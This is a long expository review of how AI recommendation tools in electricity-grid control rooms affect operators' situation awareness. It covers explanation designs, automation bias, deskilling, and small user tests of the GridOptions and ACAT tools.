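An operator who is told only to shift 100 MW south learns little about the grid. What the operator learns depends on the accompanying information, such as which problem the shift solves, what the grid will look like afterwards and how reliable the forecast is. There are good reasons to expect this information to help at all three levels of awareness, but in most experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at spotting bad advice.

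### Turning alarms into tasks

When a line trips, alarms may arrive for the breakers at both ends, the protection equipment and every neighbouring line that is now overloaded. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) report in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that upgrades to protection and control equipment have typically brought a vast increase in the alarms and data points reaching control rooms. Software can help with perception by removing duplicates and grouping alarms with a common origin, so that a dozen messages become a single one such as "line A has tripped, and line B is at 120% of its limit". At MISO in 2003, grouping software with a correct map of the grid could have matched FirstEnergy's breaker alarm to its line immediately.

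Hypervision is a proposed control-room interface that organises information and advice around the operator's tasks, not around separate data screens. In today's control rooms, operators have to connect and prioritise what they see in many separate programs, which Marot and Kelly's team consider manageable for up to about ten. Their design presents each task as a digital card:

1. Software creates a card when a forecast or a live reading reveals a problem, and adds a preliminary diagnosis.
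2. The card joins a list ordered by priority. Selecting it brings up the details.
3. New forecasts and readings update the diagnosis.
4. The card lists possible actions. The operator chooses one or proposes another.
5. The card holds the procedure for the chosen action and can send it for automatic execution when the time comes.
6. Other operators can see the same card and what their colleague has decided.

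The sixth step might have helped in Ohio, where operators on opposite sides of a hall kept separate handwritten logs. But it would have worked only if someone had entered the telephone calls, because the alarm system was producing no alarms.

Automatic ranking also introduces errors when the software puts tasks in the wrong order. In their 2020 paper on an assistant for RTE, Marot and colleagues therefore want operators to be able to create and reorder cards. Both papers describe designs, and neither measures whether operators notice more with cards than with ordinary screens.

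### Why the line is overloaded

The cards follow the decision ladder, a model of decision-making by the human-factors researcher Jens Rasmussen. An operator climbs one side from an alert to a diagnosis, weighs the options and their consequences at the top, then descends the other side by choosing a procedure and carrying it out. Novices take every step, but experienced operators jump from one side to the other because they recognise the situation and know what usually works.

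A recommendation that gives only an action lets any operator go from the alert to the procedure without diagnosing the problem. This shortcut is reasonable for experts because of their experience, but less experienced operators need the diagnosis to understand the situation. A tool that supports level 2 awareness (comprehension) therefore has to supply the diagnosis along with the action.

Much of the diagnosis of an overload is arithmetic. In the version of the two-line grid with a third path, line B would carry 510 MW if line A failed, 10 MW above its limit. The warning "line B, 102%" is correct but doesn't help much. A better one shows that line B already carries 300 MW and that 210 MW, or 70% of line A's flow, would join it. The operator can then see that reducing the flow on both lines lowers both the amount already on line B and the amount that would be added to it. If each line carried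 294 MW, line B would carry just under 500 MW after the failure.

The tool could also report the underlying cause, such as wind farms in the north producing more than forecast. The operator would then know that the problem may pass when the wind drops. Marot and Rozier's team at RTE also want the tool to give the cause of any uncertainty, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast. This is useful because an operator can telephone a substation about a missing reading, but can only wait for a better wind forecast.

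### After the action, and after the next failure

Operators had the least help with projection in 2020, and a tool can probably add the most there. It can simulate the grid with the proposed action in place, run contingency analysis on the result, and repeat this for the coming hours. An operator could do the same by hand, but rarely for several options at once.

A projection is only useful if it arrives while the operator can still act on it. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define a "last time to decide" for each action:

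*last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect*

In the earlier example of a tool that didn't display its forecast, consumption would start to rise in four hours and the idle station needed two hours to start. The operator therefore had two hours to decide, and displaying that deadline immediately would have given them level 3 awareness.

RTE's researchers give an example with two areas. At 7:00, forecasts show that an incident around 9:00 could overload lines in the first area, where three corrective actions are available. An incident around 8:30 could also overload lines in the second area, where the only remedy is a preventive action that the operator must start within a couple of minutes. Waiting is sensible in the first area, and by 8:00 the forecast problem has disappeared. In the second area, the operator has to decide based on a forecast that may be just as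 unreliable. The preventive action could also change the flows in the first area, so a simulation that covers only one area could mislead the operator.

Simulation is also useful after the operator has acted. According to Marot and colleagues, people in the industry often complain that control rooms monitor the consequences of their actions poorly, which deprives operators of feedback. A report on how the grid responded would let operators compare the result with what they expected. Over time, this should improve their mental models and therefore their ability to project future grid states without the tool.

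### One answer, or evidence about several

Most recommendation software gives an answer and then explains why it is right. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this takes control away from the person deciding and encourages them to fixate on one option. He proposes an alternative called Evaluative AI, the design that GridOptions follows. The person chooses which options to examine, and the software provides evidence for and against them and may make no recommendation.

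The difference shows up in the original two-line grid, where consumption will rise in the third hour:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No cost, and both lines are within their limits | Losing one line would load the other to 120% |
| Shift 100 MW south | The grid is secure at once | It becomes insecure again in the third hour, with no running southern station able to produce more |
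| Shift 100 MW and start the idle station | The grid stays secure through the third hour | Starting the station is wasted if consumption does not rise |

If a tool recommended the third option and gave the evidence for it and against the other two, the operator might never learn that the case for starting the station depends entirely on the consumption forecast.

Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. If grid operators work the same way, a longer list of options will not help much unless it also shows what is wrong with each one.

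He recommends the approach for decisions with medium or high stakes, when a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise describes it as a better fit for critical infrastructure and other expert fields. GridOptions meets these conditions, since its users have about an hour to work on the next day's plan. The last half-minute before the Iberian grid separated from France was too short for such exploration.

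Two experiments tested this idea in 2024 and got conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people given evidence about several possible answers were more accurate than those given recommendations, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they relied slightly too little on the machine when it was right.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. He scored them by squared error, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Evaluative AI group scored 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment is not good evidence of harm either.

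Part of the conflict may come from how the evidence appeared on the screen. In Kornowicz's experiment, participants had to click buttons to see it, and only 57 of the 91 people in the Evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides every time. The earlier experiment, he says, displayed some evidence by default. His model also performed hardly better than the participants, so they had little to gain from it. Neither result transfers easily to a control room, but a designer could reasonably conclude that evidence against an option should be visible without a click.

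### Three questions an explanation can answer

People use "explanation" for quite different kinds of information:

| Question | Example from the two-line grid | What the operator learns about |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the tool choose this? | Its settings favour redispatch over switching | How the tool reaches its advice |
| What will the action do? | Each line falls to 250 MW, and either could carry the full 500 MW if the other failed | The grid, now and later |
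| When does the tool tend to fail? | It has often underestimated flows on windy afternoons | How far to rely on the tool |

Miller makes a related point that a person using a decision tool has to judge both the world and the tool. By Endsley's definition, only the predicted effect of an action contributes directly to awareness of the grid, at levels 2 and 3. An operator could fully understand why the software recommends redispatch without knowing that the grid is one failure from an overload.

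The tool is also part of the operator's situation, since it may lose its data connection or run on an old forecast. Knowing whether either has happened today is situation awareness of the tool, while knowing how it usually behaves and where it is weak is a mental model, which operators can build in training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* distinguishes operators' mental models of the system from their models of the AI, and adds models of their own strengths and weaknesses and of how colleagues' decisions interact. When an operator has time to read only one explanation, it should usually describe the effect of the recommended action, because that knowledge remains useful if the tool stops working.

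The predicted effect of an action is the easiest kind of explanation to check. A power-flow program calculates it from the grid model and the forecast, and an operator can repeat the calculation in another program. If the answer is wrong, engineers can look for the fault in the model, the data or the calculation.

An explanation written by a language model can be readable and even correct without describing what led to the prediction. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), researchers had a model predict whether claims were true, then instructed it to explain each verdict by referring to the evidence. They edited some explanations that left out required information, but nothing in this procedure ensured that the text described what actually led the model to its verdict. Kornowicz tied his text more closely to the model by using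 a standard method to calculate how much each personal characteristic had contributed to the prediction before having a language model put the numbers into words.

A grid tool's explanation can easily mix information about the grid with a claim about why the tool chose an action. In "Shift 100 MW south, because line B would reach 120% if line A failed," the 120% figure comes from a power-flow program, but "because" implies that the overload is why the tool recommended the shift. If a neural network picked the action, that may be false even if the figure is correct.

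### Warning the operator before the tool fails

Knowing that a tool often fails on windy afternoons doesn't tell an operator whether it is about to fail on a particular afternoon. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) ran a competition to see whether software could warn operators of this. The competing agents ran a simulated grid on their own and were meant to raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their actions, so that an operator could take over in time.

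No operators took part. The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most three alarms. Each alarm used up one, and the budget recovered by one alarm every 16 hours. An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm would leave an operator too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. The agent also had to say which of three areas was in danger.

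The best agent got through 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. Judging by its scores, it named the right area in only one of those five warnings. It searched up to four steps ahead for a series of actions that would clear an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none.

A simpler rule was to raise an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. The researchers tried it on two agents that blacked out in all 24 test scenarios:

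| Alarm rule | Agent that takes no action | Agent that takes corrective actions |
|---|---|---|
| One line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 failures | 10 of 24 failures |
| The same, plus a simulation of the next line failure | 21 of 24 failures | 13 of 24 failures |

The rules worked worse for the more capable agent. That agent cleared many of the overloads that set off an alarm, so those alarms wasted the budget, and its remaining failures had less obvious causes. This suggests that the failures of real tools become harder to predict as the tools improve. Later alarm software may do better, since these rules were very simple.

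Another approach is to attach a confidence level to every recommendation and let the operator decide how to use it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, novices managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Transparency about the automation helped them use the advice more accurately, but information about its confidence did not. An alarm for the operator to take over may work better because it is a stronger signal than a percentage beside each option, but the competition could not test that.

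### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details, and some saw both.

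| What the researchers added | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Explanations led to more correct decisions overall, but there is no sign that they helped people recognise errors. Participants who saw explanations rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but this difference could easily be chance. The separate assessments did make participants less likely to reject wrong advice. Participants took agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the assessments agreed. Even the group that saw both explanations and separate assessments decided correctly only 66.9% of the time, less often than if it had accepted every piece of advice.

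The benefit of agreeing more often depends on how often the advice is right. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, then

*share of correct decisions = a × share of right advice followed + (1 − a) × share of wrong advice rejected*

For the separate assessments, the change is 0.049*a* − 0.061(1 − *a*). When *a* is 0.75, the gain is about two percentage points. The gain disappears when *a* falls to about 0.55, and below that the additional information makes decisions worse, assuming people keep responding in the same way. A grid tool might be right 95% of the time on ordinary days and far less often after an unusual combination of outages. The same display could then improve decisions on most days but worsen them after such outages, when the operator most needs to notice an error.

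Access to the underlying evidence might be a better safeguard than more explanation. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people an AI verdict on each of several claims, with two source documents they could open beside it. Participants found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, but used them less when they also had a fluent explanation. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed, but this doesn't help when a wrong explanation seems sound. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants used the AI's verdict about 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

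Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions misled both groups, whether the AI gave only a label or added a written reason or highlighted text. When it gave only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and lay people about 76%. When it added written reasons, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

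Unlike these people, a grid operator can often test the advice before deciding, by running the proposed action in a simulator. This is a good reason to expect operators to catch more errors than car buyers do, at least when they have time and the simulator doesn't rely on the same faulty data as the tool.

### Transparent automation in nuclear control rooms

Research with nuclear operators comes closer to grid work. In this research, automation is transparent when its displays show what it is doing and why. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report benefits from transparency when automation controlled individual plant components. Their third experiment, in which automation took over the steps of a procedure, did not replicate these benefits.

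*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 studies from several fields. The nine that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. In one experiment, probably from the same nuclear series, operators' awareness improved when they received spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing. However, the researchers measured awareness with SART, so the operators' confidence may have risen more than their knowledge. Stronger support comes from a study of helicopter crews working with uncrewed aircraft, in which showing the software's reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty raised SAGAT scores.

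A device that adjusts one transformer is like the component automation in these experiments, where transparency helped. A tool that plans a day of switching across nine substations is more like the automation that carried out procedures, where transparency showed no benefit. The operator's job also differs, because the nuclear operators mostly supervised automation that was already acting, while a GridOptions user has to decide whether to act.

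## How can a recommendation tool weaken an operator's understanding?

An operator who finds a remedy by hand learns about the grid while looking for it. Before shifting 100 MW in the two-line example, the operator has to read both flows, work out what one line would carry alone, and find out which southern stations have spare capacity. With a recommendation tool, the operator can approve the same shift without doing any of this.

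### From finding an answer to approving one

People remember information better when they work it out themselves than when someone gives it to them, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who approves a good recommendation may be unable to say ten minutes later how much spare generating capacity is left in the south. This would probably show first in telephone calls and handovers. If a neighbouring company asked why a flow had changed, the operator would know that the tool recommended the change but would have to look up the reason.

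Automation bias affects what operators do with evidence they already have. An operator commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by shifting power to a station after a colleague has phoned to say it is about to shut down. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine has given no warning. FirstEnergy's operators made this error in 2003, when they gave more weight to the silence of an ordinary alarm system than to calls from AEP.

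Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking an automated system too rarely. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for people's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals.

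Control-room operators nearly always have several tasks at once, so complacency can develop during an ordinary shift. Someone with ten things to watch will sensibly check one of them less often if it has been right for months. Checking it less often causes problems only when it is wrong.

A tool's screen can also draw attention away from the rest of the grid, even when the advice is good. In an air traffic control simulation, more automation shifted the assisting controller's attention from the radar to the decision-support display. A grid operator comparing three switching strategies for an overloaded line might miss a rising voltage in another region. GridOptions would not flag it, because voltage is not among its objectives.

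All of this contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people intervene more slowly or less well after automation has been doing the work. In its slides, Endsley's company, SA Technologies, distinguishes the difficulty of detecting that the system has failed from the difficulty of then understanding what state it is in. Each can cause a delay, and the delays add up. In the earlier example, the tool lost its data connection an hour before the deadline for starting the idle southern station. An operator who took 40 minutes to notice and another 30 to rebuild the forecast would miss that deadline by ten minutes, although either delay alone would have left enough time.

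Operators can also lose track of the tool's state. The slides cite an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A GridOptions user who selects an old forecast makes a similar mistake.

### What happened when the automation failed

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. An expert system, an early kind of AI that applies programmed rules, helped participants to varying degrees and then failed. Where participants' awareness was low, they took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control participants had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing of information.

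In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, including this one, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more at the same stage of the work, or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing data. They calculated a rank correlation between each outcome and the degree of automation, where +1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent trend.

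| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked but left them worse at the task when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is one of the clearest cases, where the level of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both awareness and performance after the failure.

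The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In a grid control room, contingency analysis does the former and a tool like ACAT does the latter. Six experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a failure. The average correlation between degree of automation and that performance was −0.90, which is not decisive with so few experiments.

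The evidence on awareness is weaker than it looks in the table. Five of the eleven experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so part of the evidence has the circularity that Flach warned about. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported one of the gains. In that experiment, 30 people ran a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. Their awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, but they recovered less well from failures if it had also been carrying out the actions. This is mildly reassuring about tools like GridOptions, which leave the switching to the operator.

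### Do licensed operators fall as hard?

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing an artificial task. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Professionals could well respond differently, since they can draw on years of knowledge and talk to colleagues.

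Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also doubt that "degree of automation" means much in a real control room, where many automatic devices run side by side. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe trying to classify six realistic nuclear scenarios by how automated they were. They tried counting the automatic actions, adding up how long these lasted, and subtracting the manual work, but almost any classification was possible. A grid control room is just as mixed, with automatic generation control acting alone while an operator reads suggestions from another program.

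Their main evidence is an experiment in a full-scale nuclear simulator, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019). Licensed crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Awareness rose with the degree of support, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and performance after a failure did not change measurably.

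The 2018 slides describe two more studies. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure, although the participants were mostly engineers working alone. In the other study, crews supervised while automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew might have been out of the loop and had experts examine the 17 most likely cases. They concluded that the expected decline had not occurred.

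Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 2019 experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant failed, but the software supporting the crews kept working. Fault-management software may well help people handle a fault, provided the software itself doesn't fail.

They also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. Crews judged which plant readings were important, which is different from knowing what the readings were. In the two-line grid, an operator could score well by knowing that the flow after a failure matters, without knowing that it would be 600 MW. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect on performance. It also did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. Finally, the operators'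 own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems fit the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given them little weight. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve matters most for recommendation tools. Jamieson and Skraaning also appear to have classified performance in the same experiment in two ways. They listed it as routine performance in their 2018 table and treated it as performance after a failure a year later. The nuclear experiments are good evidence that skilled crews can work with automation that works correctly without losing track of the plant, which the student experiments would not have suggested. They provide little evidence about what the same crews would do if the software gave them a wrong instruction.

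Research in other settings has a similar gap. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that rail signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even when traffic was disrupted, but disrupted traffic differs from faulty software. *Automation Inflicted Differences on Operator Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* reports that time pressure and how critical the situation was influenced operators' performance at the Swedish nuclear plant Ringhals more than the level of automation did. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes new simulator experiments that may provide better evidence because the automation itself causes trouble, for example by hiding a fault in the plant.

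### Forgetting how to manage without it

These experiments lasted hours or days, which is too short to show whether a tool erodes an operator's skill, because skill takes years to fade. Marot and colleagues nevertheless count over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. Operators who receive persuasive recommendations every day may gradually lose the expertise they gained by solving problems by hand, and then need it urgently when the tool fails.

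This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the ironies of automation. Automation takes over the easy work and leaves people the hardest cases, for which they need more skill but get less practice. Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues (2019), in *The future role of human operators in highly automated electric power systems*, likewise expect that grids will still need human operators in extreme conditions.

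For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed 18 people from Nordic control rooms, research and industry, nine of whom had worked as operators, and received questionnaires from 15 operators at transmission companies. Many interviewees feared that more automation would turn operators into passive observers who lose skills and come under stress when something breaks. One questionnaire respondent asked about the manual procedures, "will we forget how to do it without automation?" An interviewee from a transmission company noted that operators now get much of their training by doing the job. If a computer makes the decisions, they lose that training unless the company replaces it.

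Of the 15 operators who completed the questionnaire, 12 expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about such tools. Part of the reason is that the Nordic electricity market is moving from hourly to quarter-hourly trading periods. One operator wrote that everything would have to be automated because nobody could repeat the present manual work every 15 minutes. Even operators who keep all their skills may therefore be too slow to take over as a backup once the job has been redesigned around software.

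Skills may also change rather than fade. One respondent expected to become good at fixing bugs and learning how algorithms work, but doubted that operators wanted those skills. Another complained, "We double-check everything," and wished that staff could "calculate and model once and trust the processes". The second check is what would catch a wrong number, though the wish to skip it is understandable in a busy control room.

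Bad experiences with their tools may be keeping these operators alert for now. Nine of the 15 were dissatisfied with their current tools, and some described software that gave wrong answers or reached the control room before it had been fully tested. People who expect a tool to be wrong will probably keep checking it, so over-reliance could become a bigger danger as tools improve. However, Svensson's respondents reported what they expected to happen, and she did not test whether anyone's skills had declined.

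Skill loss would affect operators at different times. An operator with 20 years' experience built a mental model of the grid before the tool arrived and can compare the tool's advice with it. Recruits who start with the tool have to build that model while the tool solves most of the problems they would have learned from. The first users of a new tool are often senior staff, as they were with GridOptions, so a company could run a successful trial and not discover the skill loss until they retire. Even a veteran's mental model can go out of date as new wind and solar plants change the usual power flows, especially if the veteran no longer works through the changes by hand.

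### A third line that carries nothing

A tool can also mislead an experienced operator by calculating correctly from wrong data. In a variation on the example of two lines carrying 300 MW each, a third identical line, C, is switched off. The tool recommends closing it, meaning connecting it to the grid. The three lines would then carry 200 MW each. If one failed, the other two would carry 300 MW each, or 60% of their limit. No power station would have to change its output, so this costs less than shifting 100 MW south.

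But line C is out for maintenance, and the grid model lists it as available because of a record-keeping error. The operator accepts the advice and closes the circuit breakers at both ends of the line. The maintenance crew has locked other switches open for safety, so no power flows through line C, and lines A and B still carry all the power.

| | Tool's prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on lines A and B | 200 MW each (40%) | 300 MW each (60%) |
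| Flow on line C | 200 MW (40%) | 0 MW |
| Each remaining working line if A fails | 300 MW (60%) | 600 MW (120%) |

The operator could easily miss this because the tool predicted a loading of 60% after a failure, and the meters on lines A and B show 60% now. Someone who remembers only the number will find it on the screen and feel reassured. No alarm sounds, since both lines are within their limits. The operator has read the meters correctly (level 1 awareness) but wrongly believes that the grid is secure (level 2), when one failure would overload it.

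An operator who predicts the effect before acting can catch the error within moments. Dividing 600 MW over three lines gives 200 MW each, so the meters on A and B should fall by 100 MW. When they don't move, the operator knows something is wrong, but not yet what. The operator can then make the 100 MW shift after all, while a colleague phones the maintenance crew.

Testing the recommendation in a simulator would not have helped if the simulator used the same grid model, because it would also have predicted 200 MW. A clear explanation could even have made things worse, since the tool's reasoning is sound for a grid in which line C works. The operator's prediction exposes the error because the operator compares it with a meter reading, which does not depend on the maintenance record.

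Even this check can fail. Suppose the wind drops just as the operator closes the line, and the total flow falls to 400 MW. Lines A and B now carry 200 MW each, exactly as predicted, so the operator could notice the mistake only from the zero reading on line C's meter. The grid is secure for the moment, because one line can carry 400 MW. When the wind returns and the total rises back to 600 MW, the grid becomes insecure again, and the operator has no reason to expect it.

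Skraaning calls failures of this kind systemic because the software works as designed but receives bad input from faulty equipment or data around it. His example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the automation acted on unreliable input. MISO's line-monitoring program had a similar problem in 2003. People in the field often know things that are missing from the database, and Svensson warns that automation may reduce the information operators receive from field crews. In the line C example, the crew working on the line could have corrected the record with one telephone call.

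### A better tool, and fewer errors caught

Developers can reduce such errors by making a tool more accurate, but operators may then check it less. An invented count shows how the two effects combine over 1,000 recommendations:

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Share the operator catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 80% (40) | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 30% (3) | 7 |

In general, if *N* is the number of recommendations, *a* the tool's accuracy and *c* the share of errors that the operator catches, then

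*errors that pass = N × (1 − a) × (1 − c)*

The operator might catch a smaller share of the better tool's errors because they are rarer. At five recommendations a shift, the first tool would be wrong about once every four shifts and the second about once every 20. An operator using the second tool gets much less practice at spotting errors and has much less reason to look for them.

Fewer errors get through with the better tool, even though the operator catches a much smaller share of them. Even if the operator caught none, only 10 errors would get through, no more than with the first tool. The drop in the share caught therefore doesn't show that the better tool made the grid less safe.

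The count does not reflect that some errors are more serious than others. If the seven errors do more than about 1.4 times as much damage on average as the ten, the more accurate tool does more damage overall. This could happen if developers remove the common mistakes first, leaving those that occur only during unusual combinations of outages, when the grid has the least margin. The remaining errors could also be trivial. A company would therefore need to know which errors remain, as well as how accurate the tool is.

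Errors may also come in clusters. The wrong record for line C could produce bad advice every few minutes until someone corrects the record, so all seven errors might occur on one afternoon. The count leaves out the good recommendations that a suspicious operator refuses, and the hours when the tool is unavailable and the operator has to work from memory and skill. It also doesn't include an operator working without a tool. Both tools would be an improvement over an operator who made 20 bad decisions in the same 1,000 situations, but not over one who made five.

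## What have tests with control-room operators shown?

The counts of caught and missed errors above are invented. Real counts would require a test in which researchers made a recommendation tool sometimes give bad advice, and none of the three tests closest to grid operation did that. Two of them tested grid tools, GridOptions and ACAT, with nine people in total. In the third, people ran a simulated chemical plant, some with an AI tool and some without. Only this test measured situation awareness, which was lower among people with the tool, but the researchers asked the two groups different questions.

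### GridOptions and its eight users

In 2025 Viebahn and colleagues reported a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked alone through 11 sub-tasks in TenneT's control room. Finishing a sub-task without help counted as complete success, and finishing it with help counted as partial success. No operator failed a sub-task. Four had no trouble, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

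The researchers chose three of the eight participants for a second session. They picked two who had done very well in the first, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the results, and one who had done less well. The three did a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
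|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The task score is good evidence that the tool's current users can operate it, because the test included all of them and the researchers couldn't have picked a sample likely to do well. The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence, because the researchers picked most of the participants for those measures.

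The workload score is also hard to use. The operators did not do the same tasks without GridOptions, so there is no evidence that it saved them effort. Viebahn and colleagues offer their scores as a baseline for later versions, but the workload score was already zero, the lowest possible, so the scale could only show an increase.

The trust questionnaire covered the operators' confidence in AI decision tools generally, as well as their willingness to use this one every day, so the score of 69.2 partly reflects their views on AI tools in general. The operators had little experience with such tools, were neutral about relying on AI and disagreed about how much transparency they needed, but thought AI could help in their work. The score is neither good nor bad in itself, because the right amount of trust depends on how often the tool is right, which the test did not examine.

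The last two rows compare the three operators' actions with the 20-step routine the designers intended. The operators departed from it only when they skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to move, which is a sign of a good mental model. However, none of the 20 steps is a check against anything outside the tool. Stopping to test a strategy in another program would probably have lowered both scores, so the scores indicate predictable use, which isn't necessarily careful.

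Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never offered a poor solution during the test, and that stress or a heavier workload might change the results. They also did not ask the operators about the grid, so an operator could get full marks on all 11 sub-tasks without knowing which line would be closest to its limit at midday, or what would happen if the solar power forecast turned out too low.

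### ACAT and one engineer

The ACAT pilot had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several electricity companies and knew real-time operation. Wenskovitch and colleagues put the engineer in a replica control room with a simulated 118-bus grid. After a day of training, the engineer solved seven scenarios (three easy, three medium and one hard) both with and without ACAT, on different days. The engineer always had an operations manual and a second copy of the simulator for testing solutions.

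The researchers scored the results in two ways. The action penalty adds up the engineer's changes, such as generation moved and equipment switched. The system penalty adds up how far equipment was still outside its limits at the end. They also measured heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall when mental effort rises.

| Scenario | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
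|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 591 | 0 (solved from memory) | 2 | 1 |
| Easy 2 | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Easy 3 | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Medium 4 | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Medium 5 | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Medium 6 | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Hard 7 | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The engineer was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and changed more of the grid in four. Neither ACAT nor scenario difficulty significantly predicted the time taken. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the engineer met every scenario at least twice and could remember earlier attempts. In the fourth scenario, ACAT seemed to halve the action penalty, but another attempt without ACAT reduced the penalty to 285 and took only 150 seconds.

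ACAT's strongest result came in the hard scenario, where the ordinary contingency analysis could not find a solution. The engineer had only the manual in one run, and both the manual and ACAT in the other. With ACAT, the engineer removed every violation but took three minutes longer than with the manual alone, which left slight violations (a system penalty of 0.88).

ACAT gave some wrong advice, which the researchers had not planned. It too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The engineer solved every scenario without doing so. ACAT did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations. It also identified places by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation. The engineer said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and often ignored it.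 In five of the seven scenarios, average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, about a point below trust in the written procedures.

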